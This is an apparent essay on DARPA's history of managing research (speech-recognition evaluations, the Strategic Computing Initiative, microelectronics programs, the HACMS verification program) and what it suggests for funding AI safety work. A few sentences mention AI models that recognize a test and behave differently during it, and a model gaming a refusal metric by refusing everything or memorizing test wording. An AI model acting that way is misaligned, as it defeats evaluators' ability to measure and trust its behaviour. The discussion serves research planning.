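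*Babel*, Harper's briefing on a later speech program for the intelligence agencies, gives an example. A speaker says "it is hard to recognize speech", and the system transcribes it as "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". The scoring counts "it's" as correct, "wreck" and "beach" as substitutions for "recognize" and "speech", and "a" and "nice" as insertions. Four errors in a six-word sentence give an error rate of 67 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system inserts enough extra words.

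A single score says little, but a series of scores on comparable tests lets a manager see whether a field is moving. Liberman's experience was that error rates fell by a roughly fixed percentage each year until they leveled off. Suppose that the best system on a new task starts at 40 percent and that each year's best system makes a fifth fewer errors than the last:

| Year | Word error rate | Improvement on the year before |
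|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | – |
| 1 | 32.0% | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 20.5% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 13.1% | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 4.3% | 1.1 points |

These figures are invented, but they show why a manager needed patience and large test sets. By the tenth year, the system's error rate would be close to the 2 to 4 percent that Harper's briefing gives for human transcribers. No year after the first few would have looked like a breakthrough. Each year's gain would itself be the sum of many smaller ones, and Liberman jokes that a 1 percent improvement was a reason to open champagne.

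The organizers also kept changing the task. NIST's history of its speech tests, which Harper reproduces, starts in the late 1980s with people reading aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Later tests used 5,000 and then 20,000 words, followed by news broadcasts and telephone conversations, some in Arabic and Mandarin. Error rates rose again with each harder task. Choosing the next task was perhaps the strongest way DARPA's managers could steer research, because it decided what hundreds of people would try to improve.

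### Whether scoring favored statistics

Most AI researchers in the 1970s favored logical rules, but by the 1990s the best speech systems relied on probabilities learned from data. Liberman argues that the common task helped cause this change. Speech is often ambiguous, and the same stretch of sound could be "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach". When programs must make thousands of such choices, the one that estimates the probabilities best will score highest. Statistical methods also need as much training data as possible, so they made shared data more valuable. This attracted more teams to the common task, which further favored statistical methods.

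The argument is persuasive about how statistical methods spread, but those methods arose before the common task. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had developed the theory of hidden Markov models in the 1960s. James Baker applied it to continuous speech at Carnegie Mellon with money from the first DARPA program, although the approach was far from mainstream AI research there. In 1975 James and Janet Baker moved to IBM, one of the few places then working on continuous speech with large vocabularies. Frederick Jelinek's group there developed statistical models of which words tend to follow one another. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, dates a major paper by Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Robert Mercer on the statistical approach to 1983, several years before DARPA's formal evaluations began.

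The 1976 results also weaken the idea that scoring by itself favors statistical methods. Harpy, the system that met the targets, kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. With a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, designers could write down in advance most of what a speaker might say, but this was much harder for a newspaper or a telephone call. The later evaluations probably favored statistical methods both because DARPA kept score and because it kept choosing larger, less predictable tasks.

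Without DARPA, IBM would almost certainly have continued its statistical work, and cheaper computers would have drawn others to it. But IBM had led in statistical methods for about ten years without persuading the rest of the field to adopt them. The common task let researchers using these methods show publicly that they got better results, and it required the winners to explain how. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. It seems reasonable to credit DARPA with speeding up the change by some years, and with doing more to spread the habit of testing than to spread any particular technique.

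The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA gave the company the first of a series of contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary, and IBM released a competing product within months. The National Research Council traces Dragon's software directly to the work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. DARPA's managers thought that the program behind this work had failed, and its numerical targets had rewarded a different system, but it paid for an early version of the method that eventually succeeded.

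Liberman and Wayne wrote AI Magazine's history of these programs, and Liberman founded the data consortium. Both had good reason to think well of the method. The volunteers and the commercial products are harder to attribute to insiders' enthusiasm.

### The costs of chasing scores

Kenneth Church, the best-known critic of the scoring culture, helped to create it. In the early 1990s he co-founded a series of workshops for language research based on large collections of data, then a minority interest. He later wrote that the founders had succeeded in making room for their own work, "but now there is no longer much room for anything else".

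Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, describe a literature full of papers that report a record score, often without explaining why the method works, and contribute little else of lasting value. These papers crowd out other kinds of research. Linguists and dictionary makers who once attended the field's main conferences feel less welcome, and reviewers sometimes dismiss the hand-built language resources these people spent years on. Claims that a system has beaten humans on a test can also raise expectations that the system cannot meet elsewhere.

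One of their examples bears directly on AI safety. In 2019 the organizers of a shared task on answering questions about texts announced several aims, including interpretability, robustness and error analysis. The task's page led with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners, but didn't mention those aims. The organizers reported accuracy because they had a number for it and apparently had no equivalent for the other aims.

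An accurate score can also measure the wrong thing. In 2006, IBM began work on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with a system designed for a NIST question-answering test. It did not work well enough on the show's questions, and IBM needed five more years to beat the best human players.

In 1999, the National Research Council raised the related worry that when every team quickly adopts the winning technique, fewer teams explore alternatives. Dragon's statistical approach was unusual in the 1970s, and the field might have dropped that approach if it had standardized on the 1976 winner.

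Church and Hestness defend evaluation as better than letting the highest-paid person's opinion settle an argument, which is roughly what it replaced. Church and Kordoni, who also defend the method, blame poor leadership and unreliable peer review for the excess of score-chasing. They cite one of NIST's own evaluation series, the Text Retrieval Conference, as a better model. Its participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results, and its organizers' overview papers compare whole families of methods, so readers learn which approach works better as well as which team won.

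DARPA's managers had tried to protect variety too. By 1994 they were using a "hub and spoke" design for speech tests, in which all teams took a central test and could choose additional tests on more specialized problems. Weinstein thought the design had balanced common evaluation with diverse research. These remedies depend on someone with authority over the rules, and often nobody has that authority over a public leaderboard that anyone can enter.

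### What a safety field would need

Speech recognition had an advantage over much of AI safety because an ordinary listener can write down the right answer. Human transcribers disagree on only a few words in a hundred. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what a correct explanation is, so they have no equivalent of a transcript to score against. DARPA's Explainable AI program later had to find its own ways of judging explanations.

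A safety field would therefore first need a measurable target that is hard to game. Church and Hestness borrow two tests of a measure from psychology. It should be reliable, giving consistent results when repeated, and valid, capturing what people care about. Word error rate does well on both if the recordings resemble real use. The share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses is easy to count, but a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, or by learning the wording of the test.

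The speech programs suggest some ways a good score can mislead. Harpy's designers narrowed the problem, as the rules allowed. Teams that test themselves every hour can fit their systems to the quirks of the development data, so NIST kept a separate test set hidden. AI safety adds a difficulty that speech researchers never faced, because a safety measure may have to work on a system that can recognize a test and behave differently during it. In robustness research, a human opponent can study the test and invent a new attack, so a fixed test suite goes out of date.

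Scoring should also take little time and effort. Researchers could test their systems hourly because a program did the marking. Progress was slower to measure where DARPA needed human judgment. In its GALE translation program, which ran from 2006 to 2011, NIST counted the edits needed to make a translation fluent and accurate once a year. A safety field could also rely on yearly human scoring, but its researchers would get far less feedback.

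By these standards, formal verification looks the most promising of the safety fields, because a computer can check a proof quickly and is very hard to fool. A team could still score well by proving something true but unimportant. Robustness comes next, as long as someone keeps developing new attacks. Interpretability is furthest from meeting the standards. Researchers could create a right answer by planting a known flaw or rule in a model and scoring methods on whether they find it, but methods that find planted flaws might not find the ones that arise on their own.

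The final requirement is that teams explain their methods to one another. University laboratories in the 1990s accepted this in return for data and money. AI companies need both less and may prefer to keep their methods secret. If they didn't share them, a manager could still rank their systems, but the best technique would spread much more slowly.

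## The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

While DARPA was rebuilding its speech research, it tried to plan the whole route to machine intelligence. Its managers had usually backed promising laboratories or single problems. The Strategic Computing Initiative treated building intelligent machines as one large problem, and the agency planned to develop the components together and then connect them. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman had finished, and they never got full access to its records. They relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home.

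The early 1980s were a good time to raise money for AI research. The Reagan administration was expanding the defense budget, and Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" program to build intelligent computers. Nilsson (2013) recalls in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* that expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, were also showing great promise by then, as were image and speech understanding.

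### A plan in five layers

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that the agency issued that October, has five layers. Work in each layer would supply the one above it. From the bottom up, they were:

1. infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service that made prototype chips;
2. microelectronics, in silicon and gallium arsenide;
3. computer architectures, especially parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at once;
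4. AI functions, including vision, speech, natural language and expert systems;
5. three military applications: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. It planned to spend $295 million in the first three, with 54 percent going to chips, architectures and AI functions, which it called the technology base. The applications would get 16 percent, and infrastructure would get most of the rest.

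The planners worked backward from each application to the computing it would need. They wanted the land vehicle to travel up to 50 kilometers across country, at up to 60 kilometers an hour, on a route it chose itself. They estimated that navigation would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, roughly 250 to 3,300 times what the most powerful conventional computers could do. The planners got these figures by scaling up laboratory experiments, so they assumed that the laboratory methods would work outdoors if they ran fast enough.

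### Kahn and Cooper

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocol and now directed DARPA's computing office, conceived the initiative. As Roland and Shiman tell it, Kahn thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready to advance but short of money. He expected useful applications to follow if DARPA built up the technology base, but he would not say in advance what they would be or when they would arrive. To Kahn, being asked to do so was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. In his first draft, in September 1982, he requested up to $730 million over six years and expected only one or two specific applications to get far in that time.

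Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space center and now had to get the initiative's funding from Congress. He wanted the plan to name specific military products, with dates and measures of progress. He also believed that difficult applications would advance the technology, because researchers would have to supply what a vehicle or a cockpit needed. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan to match. Kahn then agreed to supply the milestones only if the document named no author. He got them by asking researchers where their fields could be in five or ten years.

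Cooper was probably right about Congress, which had little reason to pay for a technology base that few of its members understood. But Kahn was right that nobody could work out how to make a computer see just by setting a schedule. The finished plan included both views without reconciling them. The applications started at the same time as the research they depended on, so their engineers could either wait for results that might not come or build with existing technology.

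The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the applications in 1984, but two members of its panel had doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, felt the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, thought the military needed a better understanding of its own problems more than it needed faster computers.

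### The autonomous land vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who ran the land vehicle program, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and Kelly settled on a compromise they still thought was too hard.

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over 42 months. Ronald Ohlander, another program manager, separately funded university and company teams to develop better vision software for it. DARPA signed most of their contracts between January and August 1985, and the last few in 1986. But it had also scheduled an extra demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally planned. Martin therefore built the vehicle mostly from parts it could buy.

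The result was a large fiberglass box on eight wheels, with a video camera on top. In May it followed 1,016 meters of paved road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace, using the camera to steer for 870 of those meters.

Ordinary conditions then confused the vision system, including shadows, asphalt patches, dirt on the road, and low autumn sun on polished pebbles. One program assumed that the ground was flat, which made it fast but useless on hills. Its replacement handled hills but not curves. A later version handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin's engineers realized early that no single program would work on every road.

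Martin concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, its staff ran more than 400 tests, which left little time to try the researchers' experimental software. Over the following year, the vehicle received some of that software, along with faster computers. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country by a route it had planned itself, driving around gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the road and steered around plastic trash cans. Its top speed was 20 kilometers an hour, a third of the speed in the 1983 plan.

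The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that it was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers wanted to use. The Army had shown little interest from the start. One officer pointed out that a huge, slow vehicle painted white would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

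### Parallel computing and the other results

Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture program, funded several kinds of parallel computer, including Carnegie Mellon's Warp and the Connection Machine, built by the start-up Thinking Machines. Kahn had warned in a 1983 draft that such machines would suit some kinds of work better than others. A scientific calculation usually follows a regular pattern, so a programmer can divide it among processors before it starts. The rule-based AI of the time was less regular, and nobody could tell how to divide the work until the program was running.

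Kahn's warning proved correct. Roland and Shiman report that the managers eventually gave up machine intelligence as the goal and continued the stronger parts of the program under the name "high performance computing". Its new targets were "grand challenges", mostly large scientific calculations. It is hard to say how much of this depended on DARPA. NASA had ordered a parallel computer in 1979 and received it in May 1983, before the initiative began, so parallel computing had other backers. DARPA probably contributed most by funding several competing designs at once.

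Today's AI runs on parallel chips, but it uses neural networks, whose arithmetic is regular enough to divide up in advance. The initiative's planners were right about the hardware, but they had discounted neural networks and so misjudged which kind of AI would use it. Such a misjudgment is a serious risk when one office plans for a whole field.

The other results were mixed. Speech and language systems met or exceeded the plan's predictions. Vision systems fell furthest short of the plan. DARPA never got the general-purpose expert-system tool it wanted, so each application needed its own. The battle-management system for the Pacific Fleet was the most successful of the three applications. Navy staff tested prototypes at fleet headquarters with real data, told the developers what to fix, and came to use the test bed much like a working system.

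### How procurement law changed the manager's job

In the 1960s, a program manager could phone a researcher and agree on a project before anyone wrote a proposal. Congress made this much harder. From 1983, agencies had to advertise contracts over $10,000 and wait thirty days before negotiating. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 then required "full and open competition", through sealed bids or competitive proposals, and limited contact between officials and potential contractors. Cooper had already told his staff to hold competitions whenever possible, because the initiative would soon be giving out $100 million a year and he thought this was too much to distribute through personal connections.

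Some managers felt they had lost the most useful part of the job. Paul Losleben, who had twice his earlier budget, told Roland and Shiman that he was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program". Ohlander's budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, and he mainly complained that he could not hire staff fast enough. But the rules hurt his vision program too. The research groups were now legal competitors, so he could not work out with them beforehand who would build what. This was a real handicap because the program's whole purpose was to make separate pieces fit together.

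Squires partly avoided the problem by writing a call for proposals loose enough to bring in unexpected ideas and having contracting staff deal with the bidders. DARPA's Broad Agency Announcement, which its managers still use, grew out of this method.

Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, argues that funding decisions that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months. Gilliam quotes Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, recalling that the firm could pick an adequate computer for the network, whereas competitive bidding would have added three months. But people who had done well under the old system naturally missed it, and researchers outside the favored universities had long complained that ARPA overlooked them.

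The competitions also affected who won contracts less than one might expect. Squires's call for new architectures drew 92 proposals, but five of the six contracts he signed in 1984 went to projects already under way and well known to DARPA. Only Thinking Machines was a newcomer. A call for work on expert systems drew 72 proposals, but DARPA signed only one contract in that field in 1984, and it did not come from any of them. In the first year, at least, competition seems to have taken up managers' time and hindered informal conversation more than it limited their choice of performers.

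### Why the parts did not connect

Roland and Shiman credit the initiative with some remarkable technical successes but conclude that its layers never connected. They blame two gaps in the plan. It did not make clear whether the applications were meant to pull the research along or just to sell it to Congress, and it did not explain how research with uncertain results would deliver working parts to the next layer on a fixed date.

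Nobody was responsible for coordinating the layers, and the people with ideas about how to do it soon left. Conway, Cooper and Kahn were gone by the fall of 1985. Ohlander, who left that summer, drafted a plan for moving research software into the applications, but the agency never formally adopted it. Carnegie Mellon took on the job of combining the vision teams' software into one system. Its researchers found that components from other laboratories were hard to fit together and often failed outdoors, so they decided to write what they needed themselves.

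More favorable accounts put less of the blame on management. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable because many of the goals were premature. Gilliam thinks the pressure to get vision software into real vehicles may have been for the best, since it let Carnegie Mellon show that it could do both the research and the engineering. The university had built its own test van, Navlab, with the initiative's money, and it continued the work after DARPA canceled Martin's vehicle. In the 1990s, a successor to Navlab that used neural networks reached 100 kilometers an hour on the highway.

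In a harsher review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what would have happened if the money had gone to networking, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair. Barry Leiner, who managed networking research at DARPA, could have applied for the initiative's money but chose not to, because his existing budget was adequate and he worried that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny and opposition.

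### Safety goals without a scientific basis

Poor coordination explains a good deal, but it was probably not the main reason vision fell short. Speech research belonged to the same initiative, followed the same procurement rules and lost the same leaders, yet it met its targets. Speech researchers had a statistical method that improved with more data and faster computers, while vision researchers had no general method for turning an image into a description of a scene, and having faster computers did not solve that problem. The comparison is rough because speech researchers also had DARPA's common tests, but it suggests that money and milestones could speed up work on an existing method and could not produce a new one on schedule. The milestones may even have done harm, since they rewarded Martin for getting through demonstrations.

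Some goals in AI safety resemble computer vision in 1983. Researchers have no general method for explaining why a frontier model behaves as it does. A manager who set a date for explaining such a model would probably get impressive demonstrations on carefully chosen examples. Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system will never cause harm, because nobody knows how to specify harm completely. Robustness against every possible attack may be another such goal. If each new attack needs its own defense, researchers are in much the same position as Martin's engineers, who needed a new program for each kind of road.

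Other safety goals are more like the speech work. Engineers can already prove things about small, well-defined pieces of software, such as parts of a sandbox that contains an AI agent, and measure how well a model resists a fixed list of attacks. A manager can reasonably set dates for these tasks. Where the basic method is missing, it would make more sense to fund several competing approaches and delay demonstrations until the researchers themselves think one is ready.

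## DARPA's microelectronics office when industry led, 1992–2008

The government owned most computers in 1960, but by the time the Strategic Computing Initiative ended, chip companies had most of the money and skill in their field. In the 1990s, commercial information technology was advancing faster than anything developed for the military, and Defense Secretary William Perry was urging the armed forces to adapt commercial products. DARPA's managers still wanted to influence which chips companies would make ten years later.

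Fuchs argues in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) that DARPA's program managers steered microelectronics research in this period mainly by connecting researchers. Managers came from the research community, learned what its leading members were doing, and used DARPA's money and reputation to change who talked to whom and what they worked on. Fuchs calls this "embedded network governance". It would suit an AI safety program because it needs little money compared with what companies spend, but its effects are hard to prove.

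### Four chip technologies

Fuchs studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office, which had a different name until 1999, and followed four technologies it funded. All four were meant to sustain Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. Silicon-germanium alloys and strained silicon, in which stretched crystals let electrons move faster, were funded in the mid-1990s and later went into mainstream production. Three-dimensional packaging, which stacks chips, and integrated photonics, which moves data as light, were funded after 2001 and were still unproven.

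Between September 2006 and October 2008, Fuchs interviewed more than fifty people, including DARPA officials, professors, start-up founders, and staff from Intel, AMD, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems. Each interviewee suggested further names, and Fuchs checked the resulting list against DARPA's archives. Fuchs also compared the researchers' patents and publications, went to industry conferences, and spent three hours observing a team trying to qualify for its next round of funding.

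This mix of sources makes the study more reliable than one based only on recollections. But both of the 1990s technologies it covers succeeded, which leaves it open to survivorship bias.

### How the managers connected people

To find a direction, managers began by visiting military bases to learn what the armed forces needed. They could also consult a standing council of scientists. *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, Fuchs's 2009 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the council's summer meeting. Each July, 20 to 30 leading scientists and engineers spent nearly a month with about 20 program managers discussing military problems and technologies that might solve them.

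Other meetings were informal. In the mid-1990s, one manager was discussing carbon nanotubes with Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia National Laboratories, and called Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996. Smalley arrived within two days, and Charles Lieber came from Harvard. Fuchs found no joint papers or patents among the three scientists. A study based only on papers and patents would have missed the meeting, which may have affected what each of them did next.

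The manager then funded researchers who were separately pursuing a similar idea, or rivals with different solutions to the same problem. One manager had six teams working on a very risky problem, reasoning that if only four were funded and all failed, the two left out might have been the right ones. Researchers had to present their results to one another at workshops, usually well before they would otherwise have shared them. They could show some company secrets only to the manager.

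DARPA's support also helped researchers raise money elsewhere. A professor told Fuchs that NSF funding usually came "in a second wave", after DARPA had paid for the first results. In another case, DARPA told Intel three or four times that a project was important before the company was persuaded. The question reached Intel's board, and the company set up a division. DARPA's managers did not intend to keep funding a project once a company had taken it over.

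Researchers generally told Fuchs that the ideas were theirs, while a former office director said everything depended on a manager with passion and vision. Fuchs thinks both descriptions fit, because managers chose among researchers' ideas, as Licklider's office had. One manager said it was impossible to sell a program inside DARPA without three or four promising ideas from researchers. Licklider's researchers had few other sources of large sums, but in the 1990s DARPA had to persuade companies to spend their own money.

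### Silicon-germanium

Silicon-germanium is the best documented of Fuchs's four cases. Adding germanium to silicon changes its band gap, the energy an electron needs to carry current, and allows faster transistors. The alloy also costs much less than gallium arsenide, which manufacturers then used for many high-frequency chips.

A DARPA manager told Fuchs that two people had first shown that the idea was possible: Eugene Fitzgerald, the founder of the company Amberwave, and Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles. Woo brought a chart of the band gap at different concentrations of germanium, but it had only two data points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small award.

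The manager also called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who was already working on the alloy, and gave IBM about $2 million. DARPA then had Fitzgerald and Meyerson present their research to each other at its workshops. The manager described DARPA's money as "the validation for IBM to spend their own money" and IBM's decision to invest as the tipping point.

Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three researchers were doing. That may be true of their unpublished results, but Fitzgerald and Meyerson had probably read each other's papers long before DARPA invited them to a workshop. The publication records in Fuchs's study show that both had been writing about silicon-germanium since 1986.

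IBM's *Silicon germanium chips*, a company history, doesn't mention DARPA. By its account, Meyerson joined IBM in 1980 and worked out how to grow the alloy at a low enough temperature to keep it intact. IBM gave him a team of 100, then reassigned nearly all of them when it chose another kind of transistor for its mainframes. By 1992 only Meyerson and an electrical engineer, David Harame, were left. They persuaded several communications companies to pay for the work, and IBM made its first internal investment in 1996. A 1997 strategy paper predicted revenue of over $1 billion within five years.

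A company has reasons to leave a government sponsor out of its own history. The Potomac Institute's *Proliferation of DARPA Technology* (2019) does credit DARPA, but with a later step. By its chronology, IBM began studying silicon-germanium in 1982 and paid for the first tests of a production process in 1995, a year before the investment date in IBM's own history. IBM was selling chips by 1996. DARPA then helped IBM combine silicon-germanium transistors, which handle radio signals well, with ordinary digital circuits on one chip. DARPA paid for small production runs that made testing much cheaper, and the process was ready by the end of 1998. In 1999 IBM agreed to supply a wireless networking chip to Harris Corporation, and the profits helped overcome the remaining resistance inside IBM.

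The Potomac Institute calls DARPA's investment "critical" and says companies were very reluctant to do the initial research. This account is hard to reconcile with the institute's own chronology, in which IBM had worked on the silicon-germanium alloy for more than a decade before the DARPA-backed step. The institute also wrote the study to support the same DARPA office. Most likely, DARPA was one of several outside backers that kept a neglected project going, and it sped up the combined chip, perhaps by a year or more. IBM would probably have sold silicon-germanium chips without DARPA.

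Magnetic memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, is a better example of early involvement by DARPA. The agency funded a consortium on it in the early 1990s, when, according to the Potomac Institute, there was no market to justify companies' spending. Motorola and IBM then developed the technology with DARPA's support, and a former Motorola subsidiary released the first commercial product in 2006.

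### What changed under Tony Tether

Tony Tether became DARPA's director in June 2001, with instructions from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to turn the agency into an "entrepreneurial hotbed" for the military. The September 11 attacks and the wars that followed increased the pressure for usable results. DARPA's total budget stayed about the same, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. The agency classified more of its research and put more restrictions on foreign citizens. Programs now had "go/no-go" reviews, at which teams had to meet targets set in advance or lose their funding. Many calls for proposals also barred universities and start-ups from leading a team, so they had to partner with an established company.

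Computer scientists protested, and some press articles declared the old DARPA dead. Fuchs found that the microelectronics managers were still doing much the same things as before, but with different people:

| Practice | 1992–2001 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a direction | Scientific councils, informal meetings and visits | The same councils and visits |
| Seeding a theme | Awards to leading researchers, mostly at universities | Awards to teams, usually led by an established company |
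| Sharing early results | Workshops for researchers from separate institutions | Invitation-only workshops for competing companies and their partners |
| Vouching for an idea | To NSF and to company executives | To other companies and to investors |
| Handing it over | A company begins to invest | A final phase with a plan for transition |

The first row is the least certain. Fuchs obtained the council's reports for four years of the 1990s but none from Tether's time, so could not tell whether the council's membership had changed.

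A photonics program called UNIC shows how the newer approach worked. It aimed to replace some of the wiring within chips with beams of light. The first phase gave teams nine months to build working devices, and the second gave them two years to design networks of these devices. Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun and an MIT group led the teams that reached the second phase. In 2008 Sun won the final contract, worth $44 million, with Stanford, UCLA and two start-ups as partners.

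A manager working on silicon photonics told Fuchs that DARPA never ordered two groups to work together. The call for proposals required a process that commercial chip factories could use, which gave inventors a reason to find an industrial partner. This helped keep inventors from developing impressive laboratory devices that nobody could manufacture. The same gap between research and application had hurt the autonomous land vehicle.

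Companies valued the workshops because no firm could change chipmaking by itself. Different firms designed the chips, supplied the parts and built the systems, and they all had to prepare for the same technology. One industry researcher said you had to "convince your competition this is the right thing to do". A professor who had attended a workshop complained angrily that the companies told one another their plans and were "all doing the same thing". Both may have been right, because agreeing on a direction makes it easier for suppliers to invest but leaves fewer people working on alternatives.

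Some people in industry were less impressed. An employee of one established company said that its DARPA-funded work had never produced anything of commercial value, though the company's laboratories held DARPA contracts at the time. A start-up founder worried that designing for a market ten years away would distract the company from the products it had to sell now, but the start-up later joined a DARPA team.

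### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to learn how the managers worked, including who called whom, why a manager chose one researcher over another, and what happened at a meeting that led to no publications. Managers and researchers had different interests but described the same practices, so their description is probably accurate.

Fuchs's interviews are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without DARPA. Interviewees were recalling events from up to fifteen years earlier, and managers had reason to remember their awards as decisive, as researchers did to remember the ideas as their own. Finding interviewees through one another's recommendations also tends to miss people outside the network, including any who reached the same results without DARPA's help.

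Even the engineers' own published history was incomplete. In *The early history of IBM's SiGe mixed signal technology*, Harame and Meyerson (2001) described how a small group persuaded IBM to enter a business it knew little about. King (2002) corrected the account in *Comments on "The early history of IBM's SiGe mixed signal technology"*, crediting a team from Stanford and Hewlett-Packard.

*An organizational perspective to funding science* (Colatat, 2015) provides the best later support for Fuchs. Colatat interviewed 39 DARPA managers and DARPA-funded scientists, then examined inventions that MIT researchers had reported to the university's patent office, matching DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that DARPA had not funded. The DARPA-funded work was at least 6 percentage points more likely to involve people who had not collaborated before.

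This is real evidence that the agency connects researchers, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it covers only one university, and DARPA's managers may have picked scientists who were already inclined to find new partners. New partnerships also don't show that a field changed direction. A later economics paper, *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, notes that systematic evidence is still scarce on how government agencies can best encourage cutting-edge innovation.

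### Conditions that differ in frontier AI

The small number of frontier AI companies would not by itself prevent a manager from working this way. Fuchs's study covered only five established microprocessor makers, and a manager can get to know five companies well. But AI companies depend on one another much less than the chip companies did. An AI company can adopt a new interpretability method without first convincing its competitors or suppliers, so it has less to gain from a joint workshop. And because there are so few companies in the field, anything it revealed there would go straight to its main rivals.

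Secrecy would also make it harder for a manager to know what companies are doing. Chip companies shared some secrets with DARPA's managers, and AI companies might do the same. But DARPA's managers serve short terms and often return to industry, so a company might be telling its plans to a competitor's future employee. Without access to unpublished work, a manager would know little more than a careful reader of published research. Companies may be more willing to share warnings about dangerous failures than methods that also make their models more capable.

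Silicon-germanium also had customers, and IBM invested once communications companies wanted the chips and it could see a large market. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, Fuchs argued that an energy agency modeled on DARPA would need a market too, and that the government might have to create one by putting a price on carbon emissions. Some AI safety methods have the same problem. If customers don't pay extra for a model whose developer understands how it works, regulation or legal liability may have to create the demand.

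DARPA's endorsement may be easier to reproduce in AI than its workshops. IBM could easily have afforded the $2 million, but outside support strengthened the position of a small group that management had nearly abandoned. The Potomac Institute recommended that DARPA look for such champions of new technology in companies' research divisions, because they can argue for it to business units with shorter time horizons. Safety researchers at AI companies could be such champions, and a program manager might help them most by giving executives an outside reason to listen to them.

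## Formal verification and the HACMS program

In August 2012 DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over remotely. Kathleen Fisher was the first of its three managers. Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability* put the estimated cost at $60 million over four years. Vehicle makers had little reason to pay for such work, because software companies seldom paid for the damage their bugs caused.

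In 2011, security researchers led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed how serious the problem was by replacing all the software in a car without touching it. One method used a song that sounded normal but contained hidden code. The code ran when the car's CD player, which shared a network with the brakes, read the disc.

Attacks like this usually exploit programming errors. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program stores more data than it has room for. The excess spills into other parts of memory, where an attacker can plant instructions. Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive, but a formal proof covers all of them. The HACMS teams set out to prove that their software had no errors of this kind.

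### Why the field was ready

Researchers had been promising bug-free software for decades. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) argue in *The HACMS program* that conditions had improved by the time DARPA tried it, because computers were faster and people other than the inventors could use many of the tools.

Automated reasoning had also improved. A verification tool can turn a question such as "can this program ever write outside its buffer?" into a very long formula of true-or-false variables. A SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a way to trigger the bug, and if it shows that none exist, the program is free of that bug. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, while the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same computer.

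Two earlier projects probably mattered more. Fisher and colleagues call them crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program. An Australian team had built seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system), and proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what their specification requires. In France, Xavier Leroy had built CompCert, a compiler that translates a programmer's code into processor instructions, and proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. These projects had already shown that useful software could be verified, so DARPA had to find out whether engineers could build a secure vehicle around a few verified parts.

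### The vehicles and the attacks

HACMS used vehicles in pairs. Researchers developed their methods on an open experimental vehicle, and engineers with access to a restricted military vehicle then applied the methods to it. The Air Team had a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. The Ground Team had a small robot and, later, a heavy Army truck. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports on its *SMACCM* project page that the Air Team's work cost $18 million over four and a half years.

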